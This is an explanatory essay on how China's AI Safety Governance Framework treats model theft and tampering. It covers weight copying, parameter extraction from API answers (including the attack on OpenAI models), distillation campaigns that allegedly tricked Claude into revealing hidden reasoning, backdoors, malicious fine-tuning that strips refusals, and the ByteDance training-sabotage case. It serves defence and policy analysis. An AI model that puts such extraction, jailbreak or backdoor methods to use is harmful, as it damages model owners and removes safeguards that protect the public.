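# Model stealing and tampering as a risk in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

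## What does the framework say about stolen and tampered models?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that classifies AI risks and proposes countermeasures. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, including "Risks of stealing and tampering", which covers people taking or altering an AI model. For example, a competitor might copy a model that was expensive to train, or an intruder might change one so that it gives wrong answers.

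A model consists roughly of parameters and an architecture. The parameters, or weights, are numbers learned in training. The architecture (TC260 writes "structure") is the design of the model's layers, including their sizes and how they connect. Anyone who has both can run the model, so stealing it can be as simple as copying some files. Tampering is any unauthorised change to the parameters, code or configuration. One kind of tampering leaves a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase in a question. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary tests usually miss the change.

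### Who publishes the framework, and what force it has

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the state body for national standards, but for AI its tie to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters more. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. They place both TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, under it. The two bodies jointly released version 2.0 of the framework. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) credits the CAC's guidance, and the release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters. Companies also take part, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments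 of version 2.0.

The framework is guidance, not law, so a developer breaks no law merely by ignoring it. Sheehan and Singer state this directly of version 2.0. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox", and the CAC announcement it translates calls version 2.0 a "technical document". By contrast, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a formal national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has an issue date of 25 April 2025 and a separate effective date of 1 November 2025.

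Still, the framework quickly feeds into such standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the technical standards that would put the framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these standards, those on labelling AI-generated content, were already in force by October of that year. SESEC, a project that keeps a European standardisation expert in China, had predicted that new Chinese standards would largely follow the framework's basic elements. A category in the framework may therefore later become a heading in a standard, which is one reason to read the framework's wording closely.

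### Where the entry stands in version 1.0

TC260 sorts the 26 risks by whether they come from the technology or from its use. Thirteen are "inherent" risks: six from models and algorithms, four from data and three from AI systems, meaning the software, hardware and supply chains around a model. The other thirteen arise in applications. Five of these concern cyberspace, three the physical and economic world, two what people believe, and three ethics. (Geopolitechs credits version 1.0 with a third class, "derivative" risks such as job losses and AI beyond human control. The text has only two classes, and it files social upheaval and uncontrollable AI under ethics.)

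The framework lists stealing and tampering as item 3.1.1(d), the fourth of six risks under models and algorithms. It comes after explainability, bias and robustness, and before unreliable output and adversarial attack. The placement is slightly odd, because a model can be opaque, biased or prone to fabrication without anyone attacking it, whereas stealing one requires an attacker. Theft might have been expected among the risks of malicious use.

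The classification makes more sense in light of the AI's role in the attack. When criminals use a model to write malicious code or crack passwords, TC260 counts that as an application risk, in item 3.2.1(d). When the model is the target, TC260 counts the risk as inherent. In its commentary on version 1.0, the legal information service DataGuidance explains that AI systems are themselves a form of property and so attract general risks such as stealing and tampering. TC260 gives a more technical reason in version 3.0, writing that models, algorithms, data and computing facilities unavoidably have defects or weaknesses, which give rise to inherent risks. On this account, theft is an inherent risk because it exploits weaknesses in the technology itself.

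Chinese developers had worried about model theft for some years before TC260 listed it as a risk. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), which compares concerns in the two countries, cites a 2021 industry report by several Chinese AI labs that noted the possibility. It also describes a later report by Tencent, the internet company, on the need to prevent leaks of model information inside an organisation and on measures to protect weights.

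### The entry, clause by clause

The entry is two sentences long, under fifty words in TC260's own English translation. It opens with what is at risk: "Core algorithm information, including parameters, structures, and functions". Parameters and structures are the numbers and the design described above. TC260 does not define "functions", but the most natural reading is the model's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for a given input. If that is right, the entry covers more than the theft of files. It also covers a rival who trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers, because that rival has taken the first model's functions, or a good part of them, without access to its parameters.

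The framework then lists four acts: "inversion attacks, stealing, modification, and even backdoor injection". Backdoor injection is a form of modification, but the word "even" suggests that the framework singles it out as the worst case.

The term "inversion attacks" is ambiguous. In English-language security research, model inversion means using a model to recover information about its training data, such as a recognisable face from a face-recognition system, which harms the people whose data was used. But the Chinese word behind "inversion" is very probably *nìxiàng* (逆向), "in the reverse direction", which is also the first half of the ordinary Chinese term for reverse engineering, *nìxiàng gōngchéng*. Reverse engineering a model means working out how it was built, which harms its owner.

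The rest of the entry suggests that "inversion" means reverse engineering. It covers attacks on parameters, structures and functions but doesn't mention training data, and the harms it lists include lost trade secrets but no loss of privacy. TC260 also has a separate item for leaks of data and personal information, 3.1.2(d), which includes "deceptive interactions" among the causes. Version 3.0 separates the two risks more clearly, explaining in its data chapter that a model's parameters contain hidden sensitive information from training, which attackers may extract. Some doubt remains because Chinese security writers also use *nìxiàng* for the privacy attack, and a translator seeing the word in a list of attacks might have had that sense in mind. But a reader who takes "inversion" in the usual English sense will probably mistake the entry for a privacy risk.

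The harms fall into two groups, one per sentence. The first is infringement of intellectual property rights and leakage of business secrets. The second is "unreliable inference, wrong decision output and even operational failures" (inference is the running of a trained model on new inputs). TC260 does not match these harms to acts, but they are easy to match. Theft and reverse engineering expose the owner's secrets while the original model keeps working, so the owner may not notice. Modification and backdoors make the model's answers unreliable, which harms whoever relies on them, who may be a customer several steps removed from the developer. Security engineers would call the first kind of harm a loss of confidentiality and the second a loss of integrity.

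In 3.1.1(d), the harm from a stolen model is commercial, and the entry does not mention what a thief might do with a working copy. Someone who has the weights of a capable model can run it without the owner's safeguards, and could use it for purposes such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. TC260 lists those dangers separately in version 1.0, among the application risks, and does not link them to theft.

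### Where the neighbouring items begin

Several other items in version 1.0 deal with attacks that look much like tampering, and the borders depend mostly on what the attacker touches.

In data poisoning, item 3.1.2(b), the attacker corrupts the training data, and the developer's own training process then damages the model. TC260 describes the effect as interference with the model's "probability distribution", which in practice means that training produces the wrong parameters. This risk is hard to separate from 3.1.1(d), because "backdoor injection" can mean either editing the finished parameters or adding doctored examples to the training set.

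In an adversarial attack, item 3.1.1(f), the attacker crafts an input that an intact model misreads, such as an image with alterations too faint for a human to notice. A backdoor trigger is also a special input and can look identical from outside, but it works only because somebody changed the model beforehand. TC260 lists nearly the same harms for both items, wrong outputs and "operational failures", so an investigator cannot tell from the harm alone which one occurred.

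The word "backdoor" appears again in item 3.1.3(a), which covers flaws in the toolkits, programming interfaces and platforms that developers use to build and run models. Here it has its older meaning from software security, a concealed way into a program. A company can have a clean model on a compromised toolkit, or the reverse.

Item 3.2.1(e), which TC260 lists among the application risks, concerns model reuse. Many developers start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model made by someone else, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own task. Models built this way can inherit the foundation model's security flaws. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who tampers with a popular foundation model can also compromise the models built on it.

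Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, to help its doctors read scans. The person who uploaded this copy has planted a backdoor that makes the model report no tumour whenever a scan carries a certain small mark. Planting the backdoor falls under 3.1.1(d). If the uploader did it by training on doctored scans, data poisoning under 3.1.2(b) applies as well. If the backdoor survives when the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own patients' records, 3.2.1(e) covers the transfer of the flaw. If a patient then goes untreated, the case also falls under 3.2.2(a), the item on economic and social risks, where TC260 mentions smart diagnosis and treatment by name and warns of threats to users' personal safety. The stealing part of 3.1.1(d) does not apply, because the original weights were freely available. TC260 has no rule for choosing among overlapping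 items. This matters little in a catalogue of risks, but anyone who wanted to count incidents by category would have to invent such a rule.

### What became of the entry in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, kept the overall structure of version 1.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes were a third class of risk, covering derivative risks from large-scale AI use, and a five-grade scale from low to extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. They cite warnings that defects in such models could spread and grow downstream, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". The first warning builds on the earlier item about model reuse. Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Geopolitechs do not mention the stealing and tampering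 entry, so it is unclear from their accounts whether TC260 broke it up in this version or only in the next. This can be checked in the full text of version 2.0, which the CAC attached to its announcement in Chinese and English.

Version 3.0, of 14 September 2026, no longer has an item specifically about stealing and tampering among its inherent risks. It keeps the three broad classes of risk, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists as endogenous, application and derivative ("endogenous" is another translation of the word that TC260 renders as "inherent"). The inherent class now has 17 items instead of 13, in four groups instead of three: models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities with their running environment.

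Altered weights and planted backdoors have moved to 2.1.1(c), "the threat of injection attacks". Most of that item covers attacks through a model's input, namely adversarial examples, which had their own item in version 1.0, and malicious instructions inserted to bypass the model's safety guardrails. TC260 adds only in the last sentence that attackers may also tamper directly with the weights or plant backdoors. Tampering fits awkwardly in this item because it requires a way to change the model file itself, while an attacker can type a malicious instruction with only an ordinary user's access. A defence against one may also do nothing against the other.

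The framework used to list model theft as a separate risk. It now lists stolen weights under 2.1.4(a), on computing power, as one possible result of insecure infrastructure. According to that item, defects, vulnerabilities and backdoors in chips, in the platforms that schedule computing jobs and in the networks that link computing sites could lead to model tampering, stolen weights, hijacked training jobs and interrupted computation. The corresponding item in version 1.0, 3.1.3(b), covered only the malicious consumption of computing resources and the spread of security threats from one part of the infrastructure to another. TC260 kept both and added the rest.

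| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to weights, planted backdoors | 3.1.1(d) stealing and tampering | 2.1.1(c) injection attacks |
| Theft of weights | 3.1.1(d) stealing and tampering | 2.1.4(a) computing power |
| Adversarial examples | 3.1.1(f) adversarial attack | 2.1.1(c) injection attacks |
| Poisoned training data | 3.1.2(b) training data | 2.1.3(d) data poisoning |
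| Leaks of training data | 3.1.2(d) data leakage | 2.1.3(e) data processing |
| Flawed or backdoored toolkits | 3.1.3(a) defects and backdoors | 2.1.4(b) components |

In version 3.0, the item on data poisoning explicitly mentions the contamination of model weights, an overlap with model tampering that readers of version 1.0 had to infer. The framework therefore covers tampering in three places, depending on whether the attacker goes through the model file, the training data or the machines.

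The framework's coverage of theft has narrowed more than its coverage of tampering. It now refers only to stolen weights, where it once listed parameters, structures and functions, and its inherent risks no longer mention intellectual property or business secrets. No item among those risks plainly covers a rival who rebuilds a model from its answers, since the rival need not exploit any defect in a chip or a scheduling platform. An employee who copies the weights with a valid password is hard to place for the same reason. It is hard to tell from the text whether TC260 meant to narrow the category or dropped these cases by accident when it reorganized the risks.

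Version 3.0 extends its coverage of theft and tampering to agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. TC260 warns that attackers may steal or contaminate an agent's stored memory and hijack its credentials. It classes these as application risks even though the AI is again the target, so the line between the two classes is less clear than it was in 2024.

Item 2.1.1(b), on unreliable safety mechanisms, may be the most useful new passage for the hospital, although it does not directly concern theft or backdoors. It states that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of an open-source model, and that no one can update or repair all the copies at once. If the original developer learned of the doctored version, it could publish a warning, but the hospital would have to find and replace its own copy.

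## How are models stolen or altered?

Someone who wants another company's model can copy its weights, calculate them from the model's answers, or train a new model to imitate it. Copying the weights yields the whole model. Calculating them, which researchers call model extraction, has produced exact copies of small models but only parts of large ones. Imitation, or distillation, produces a model with different weights and some of the same abilities. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation.

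### Copying the weights

Model weights are commonly stored at two bytes per parameter, so a model with 65 billion parameters takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The difficulty is getting access to the files. *Model Manipulation*, a short threat description from the American research institute RAND, lists insiders, stolen credentials, misconfigured systems and weak isolation among the ways to gain access.

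After the theft, the owner cannot limit or monitor how the thief uses the copy. The other routes depend on sending the model many questions, which the owner could notice.

Insiders are a proven danger to AI companies, even when they don't steal a model. A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Such documents can help a rival build a model, but they don't give it one it can run.

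### Calculating parameters from answers

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a linear model that has three inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

An outsider can enter any three numbers and read the score, but doesn't know the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ or the constant b. The outsider can work out these four unknowns with four well-chosen queries.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Score returned | What the outsider learns |
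|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 5 | b = 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 7 | w₁ = 7 − 5 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 4 | w₂ = 4 − 5 = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 15 | w₃ = 15 − 5 = 10 |

The copy is now exact. For the inputs (3, 2, 1), both models give 6 − 2 + 10 + 5 = 19. Other queries would also work if each added new information, but four queries that varied only x₁ would reveal nothing about w₂ or w₃.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that commercial prediction services were open to this attack. Many offered logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The services returned p to high precision, so an attacker could recover the score as ln(p/(1 − p)) and then solve linear equations as above. Stealing a model with d inputs this way takes d + 1 queries.

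The researchers trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to stand in for victims' models, then attacked them through the ordinary query interface. Copying two Amazon models took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the larger attack lasted about two and a half minutes. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, don't reduce to linear equations, so the team used the reported confidence values to tell one path through a tree from another. They copied two BigML trees this way in 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Withholding the confidence values, the obvious defense, slowed the attacks but didn't stop them. With up to 100 times as many queries, the team still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs.

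A large language model is much harder to copy this way. It has billions of unknowns and, more importantly, its answers depend on them through many nonlinear layers, so an attacker no longer has simple equations to solve. Earlier researchers had extracted small neural networks by changing an input very slightly and measuring the effect. But a language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the reasons the older methods fail, along with the models' size, their more complicated components and the limited precision of their outputs.

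Carlini and colleagues found one part of the model that is still linear. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h (the model's "width") is usually a few thousand. Every full list of scores is therefore a combination of only h patterns. Once an attacker has collected enough lists, each new one is a combination of the earlier ones, and the number of lists needed to reach that point is h. A standard matrix calculation on the same lists then gives W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

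Commercial services did not return full lists of token scores, but OpenAI and Google let customers see the probabilities of the top few tokens and raise the scores of tokens they chose. The team could use those two features to reconstruct the full list. OpenAI permitted tests on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
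| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The team did not extract the last layer of the GPT-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure.

One layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last layer holds about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to steal more than one layer and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. Before they published, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

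### Imitating a model

Distillation avoids the mathematical problem because it doesn't try to recover the original parameters. A developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model on them. The student can have a different architecture and will have different weights. Its developer wants similar performance on useful tasks, whereas the extraction studies aimed for the same output on every input. The teacher's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, is especially valuable for training because it shows the student how to reach the answer.

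The American complaints go back to early 2025, when OpenAI began to raise the issue publicly. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of coordinated harvesting in February 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

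Two longer sets of accusations followed in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the US agencies for signals intelligence (NSA), cybersecurity (CISA) and law enforcement (FBI), names six.

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic, February | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic, September | Accused by NSA, CISA and FBI |
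|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) | yes |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) | yes |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | yes |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | yes |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | no |
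| SenseTime | – | no figure | no |
| StepFun | – | – | yes |

The September totals cover different periods. Alibaba's total is more than twelve times DeepSeek's, but its daily rate is less than twice as high, at about 1.6 million exchanges compared with 0.9 million.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so much of the alleged traffic came through resellers known as "transfer stations", which run networks of accounts under false identities. Uren notes that academics, software developers and hobbyists also use them, often paying 70% to 90% less than the official price, and that some operators sell their customers' logs to model makers. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training. In Moonshot's case, the customers received Claude's answers thinking they came from Moonshot's Kimi model.

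As evidence for the February accusations, Anthropic cites matching internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and request metadata that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A provider would have this kind of evidence if the charges were true, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying logs. The agencies' advisory lends the charges some weight, though it has at least one error in its dates. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025.

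The Chinese newspaper Global Times asked Alibaba for comment on the June accusation but had not received a response. Its report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry. He described distillation as a widely adopted technique and called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He made these comments about the Alibaba accusation three months before Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

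### Whether distillation is theft

Both sides accept distillation as a normal technique, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale, typically through fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. Using a stolen card is fraud whatever the buyer does with the model's answers, so this part of the complaint doesn't depend on one's view of distillation.

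Breach of terms is the next easiest charge to make, and both Anthropic and the American agencies make it. But terms of use bind the customers who accept them, and a company that only buys transcripts may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, even if the seller broke them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude.

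The word "theft" is harder to justify. The developer still has its model, the student contains none of the teacher's parameters, and the provider delivered the answers through its own service. But a rival may get for a small fee what the developer spent a great deal to create, which is much the same commercial harm as losing a trade secret. The case for calling this theft seems stronger for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers. Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning, and it accuses several of the companies of tricking the model into writing it out. Obtaining something the owner deliberately withholds looks more like taking a secret than buying an answer does.

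Some critics also see a double standard, since AI companies trained their own models on other people's work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly objected that the companies claim a right to train on public data while restricting distillation of their models, according to a news summary listed beside DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇创业，获数千万美元融资*.

How much the accused companies gained is also in dispute. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of their model development. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a developer can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A large benefit is therefore plausible, but exchange counts don't measure how much a model improved. Some of the traffic also had other purposes. Zhipu, for example, allegedly used Claude to grade outputs and clean up training data.

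Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety risk because the student model learns the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. In its experiments, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little on those subjects. If this is right, unauthorised distillation carries some of the same danger as weight theft. The stealing and tampering entry in version 1.0 does not mention this danger.

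Anthropic has responded by having Claude summarise its reasoning, blocking some ways of manipulating the text that comes before it, and requiring identity checks when it suspects abuse. The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could spoil the distillers' training data, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers, perhaps without knowing it.

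### Changing a model

The most direct way to tamper with a model is to edit its weights. If someone changed w₃ in the bank's model from 10 to −10, the bank could spot the change by reading four numbers. Nobody can inspect billions of parameters this way, because a single parameter rarely has a meaning a person can check.

In malicious fine-tuning, an attacker changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. This can weaken the model's refusals or add a backdoor. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so fine-tuning is tampering only when the person has no authority to change that copy or passes the altered version off as the original.

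An attacker can also swap the file that people download or load for an altered copy or a different model, without changing the original. RAND rates model manipulation as only moderately difficult, partly because public model repositories have grown while users often have no reliable way to verify where a model came from. It also warns of tampering with the configuration and packaging around the weights, so a user can be at risk even when the weights are genuine.

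If the owner has a trusted copy of the finished model, comparing it with the current version will expose any change to the weights. Without a trusted copy, the owner has to look for bad behaviour, and a backdoor causes none until its trigger appears. Interference with a training run is even harder to catch because there is no finished model to compare against. Training runs also fail by accident, so sabotage can look like an ordinary fault.

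### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with its model training that year, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). The company denied any effect on its online services and said rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses in the millions of dollars were exaggerated.

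ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's allegation that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The court ordered Tian to pay only 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites a ruling seen by Bloomberg.

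Tian admitted on a podcast in October 2026 that he had used a program written with GPT to stop another intern's training jobs about five times over ten days. He said he did it because that intern kept shutting down other people's jobs and the managers did nothing.

Former colleagues answered with a document that describes a much longer and more serious attack. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) summarises their account, in which the trouble began in March 2024 on an image-generation project. Training kept failing until a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of a language model that the project used, and the team later found that someone had altered the weights of the copy in a shared folder. A video-generation project then suffered unexplained crashes. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle searched for the cause without a breakthrough until 30 July. The colleagues also describe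 scripts that replaced files in the training software and restored the original timestamps, so that the sabotage looked like random faults.

快科技 cautions that these are one side's allegations and that a final judgement depends on the original evidence and the courts. How to classify the case depends on which account is right. Tian says he interrupted training runs but changed no model. If his former colleagues are right, someone also tampered with stored weights, and a large company needed about four months to trace the problem. Neither account involves poisoned training data or a backdoor, although the Chinese press calls the case "model poisoning". 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported on 13 October that ByteDance's appeal was still pending.

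## What countermeasures does the framework propose, and what do they cover?

Version 1.0 matches the stealing and tampering entry to one technical measure, a general call for secure development standards. Other advice in version 1.0, such as securing the training environment, would also help, but TC260 does not link it to the entry. Together, these measures offer some general protection against theft and tampering, but none is designed to stop a particular attack. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 cover open-source models more fully.

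### The measure in the table

Version 1.0 ends with a table that matches every risk to technical measures and to broader governance measures. For the six risks from models and algorithms, TC260 lists these technical measures:

| Risk | Technical measure |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 4.1.1(a) |
| Bias and discrimination | 4.1.1(b) |
| Robustness | 4.1.1(b) |
| Stealing and tampering | 4.1.1(b) |
| Unreliable output | 4.1.1(a) and (b) |
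| Adversarial attack | 4.1.1(b) |

The framework calls for clear explanations of how AI systems reach their results (measure 4.1.1(a)) and for secure development standards at every stage from design to maintenance (measure 4.1.1(b)). The standards should remove as many "security flaws and discrimination tendencies" as possible and make models more robust.

It is odd that the framework uses the same measure for bias and theft, which have little in common. Making a model fair and robust does not make it harder to copy. The measure is more useful against tampering, because secure development standards usually limit who can change code and require a second person to review the changes. In the ByteDance case, the intern admitted stopping a colleague's training jobs, and stricter permissions might have prevented this.

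TC260 also assigns the same two governance measures to all six risks. One is research on explainability (5.6), which could eventually help people find backdoors if they learn to interpret a model's weights, but would not stop anyone from copying them. The other is a responsible system for AI research, development and application (5.4), which covers ethics reviews, best practices and training data. Under this measure, TC260 also proposes exploring copyright protection suited to AI, but does not specify whether this would protect a model's owner.

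The table's omissions may not be deliberate, because some of its other matches are strange. For example, the only technical measure it lists for item 3.2.2(a), which covers harm to patients from faulty AI diagnosis, is tracing how people use AI systems to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. Measure 4.2.1(a) is the only one in version 1.0 that mentions tampering with a model, but TC260 matches it to four of the five cyberspace risks and not to the entry on stealing and tampering.

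### Other useful measures in version 1.0

Measure 4.2.1(a) calls for a mechanism to protect models from interference and tampering "during operation". This would apply if an intruder changed the weights of a bank's loan-scoring model while the bank was using it. It would probably not help a hospital that downloads a model with a backdoor, because the tampering happens before operation begins.

TC260 advises developers to secure their model training environment, including its cybersecurity settings and data encryption (6.1(c)). It also advises them to track product versions and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier one (6.1(f)). Restoring a clean version has no effect on a stolen copy, but it is a good remedy for tampering if the developer knows when the tampering began. If someone altered the weights in March and the developer noticed in July, the versions saved from April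 to June could also contain the altered weights.

Under measure 4.1.3(d), which covers the supply chain, developers and others should consider the security of chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and repair known flaws quickly. The list doesn't mention models made by other companies, though a downloaded model could count as software. Measure 4.1.3(b) is meant to stop attacks on platforms that bring many models together from reaching the models themselves, so it seems to fit public model repositories.

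Measure 5.7 proposes a system for sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents, along with emergency plans and drills. Service providers should also report incidents to the authorities (6.2(h)). If another hospital discovered the backdoor first, the information-sharing system could warn everyone else who had downloaded the same copy.

The most concrete advice on access is in 6.3(d), which recommends strong passwords and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). TC260 gives this advice to users in key sectors such as government and health, but offers no equivalent advice to the developers who hold the weights.

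### How the measures fare against four attacks

Version 1.0 has general measures that bear on each of the attacks below, but no specific defence against any of them.

| Attack | Closest measures in version 1.0 | Usual defences |
|---|---|---|
| An insider copies the weights | 6.1(c) secure training environment | Access control, encryption |
| An outsider calculates parameters from answers | 4.2.2(a) removing features open to abuse; 6.2(f) risk monitoring | Less detailed answers, query monitoring |
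| A rival distils the model | 6.2(f) risk monitoring; 6.2(i) right to end service | Query monitoring, watermarks |
| A user downloads a backdoored copy | 4.1.3(b) platform security; 4.1.3(d) supply chain security | Signed model files |

Access control limits who can read or move the weights. A company might give access only to the few engineers who need it, require two people to approve any copy, and block large transfers out of its network. Encryption scrambles the stored file so it is useless without a key. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an American AI evaluation organisation, includes encryption and limits on internal access.

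Neither defence is complete. Some staff need access to do their jobs, and a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. An insider who controls that computer may be able to copy the weights once they are decrypted. Measure 6.1(c) mentions encryption only for data in the training environment. It does not cover the servers that handle customer requests, which also hold a copy of the finished model.

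Providers can return less information to counter extraction by query. OpenAI and Google did this when they changed the features that had let researchers recover a model's last layer. Measure 4.2.2(a) gives similar but more general advice, to cut features "that might be abused". TC260 seems to have had other abuses in mind, because the table matches this measure to crime and to dual-use (civilian and military) technology.

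Query monitoring means looking for customers whose queries resemble an attack, such as thousands of systematically varied inputs or repeated requests for the model to write out its reasoning. Attackers can make this harder by spreading their queries over many accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's February 2026 accusations averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy, honest customer could easily send. The provider therefore has to link the accounts, for instance through shared payment methods.

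TC260 asks service providers to monitor risks in real time (6.2(f)) and to reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse (6.2(i)). Both measures would help against distillation if the provider's terms forbid it. However, TC260 also calls for strict limits on AI systems that analyse users' questions to profile their identity, preferences or "personal mindset" (4.2.3(b)). A provider could probably look for distillation without building such profiles, but TC260 does not explain where monitoring should stop.

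Version 1.0 also has rules for the company doing the distilling. The company should use training data from legitimate sources (4.1.2(e)), obtain the data in a compliant way (6.1(b)) and respect intellectual property when selecting it (4.1.2(b)). A developer that collected a rival's answers through fake accounts would have trouble meeting the first two. It is less clear whether the developer also infringed intellectual property, because that depends on who, if anyone, owns the answers.

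A watermark can help an owner show that someone copied or distilled a model, but it does not prevent the copying. One kind is a faint statistical pattern in the model's answers, which a model trained on those answers may pick up. Another is a set of secret questions to which the owner has trained the model to give unusual answers. If there are ten such questions and an unrelated model has an independent 1% chance of giving each unusual answer, the probability that it gives all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. A suspect model that gives all ten is therefore almost certainly a copy or was trained on the original's answers to those questions. However, further training can remove a watermark, and so can rewording the answers.

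Measure 5.2 proposes visible and hidden labels on AI output to tell people where content came from. These labels would help against distillation only if they survived in the training data. A label stored in a file's metadata is lost when someone copies only the text.

Signed model files are the most direct defence for the hospital. The developer computes a short fingerprint from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature with the developer's public key. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, so the check fails.

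A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was clean to begin with. If the uploader offered the doctored model as their own improved version, they could sign it themselves and the check would succeed. The hospital would then have to decide whether to trust the uploader. TC260's measure 5.2 comes close to this defence by proposing digital certificates for AI systems that serve the public, but a certificate that identifies a service doesn't necessarily verify the model file behind it.

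### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 add

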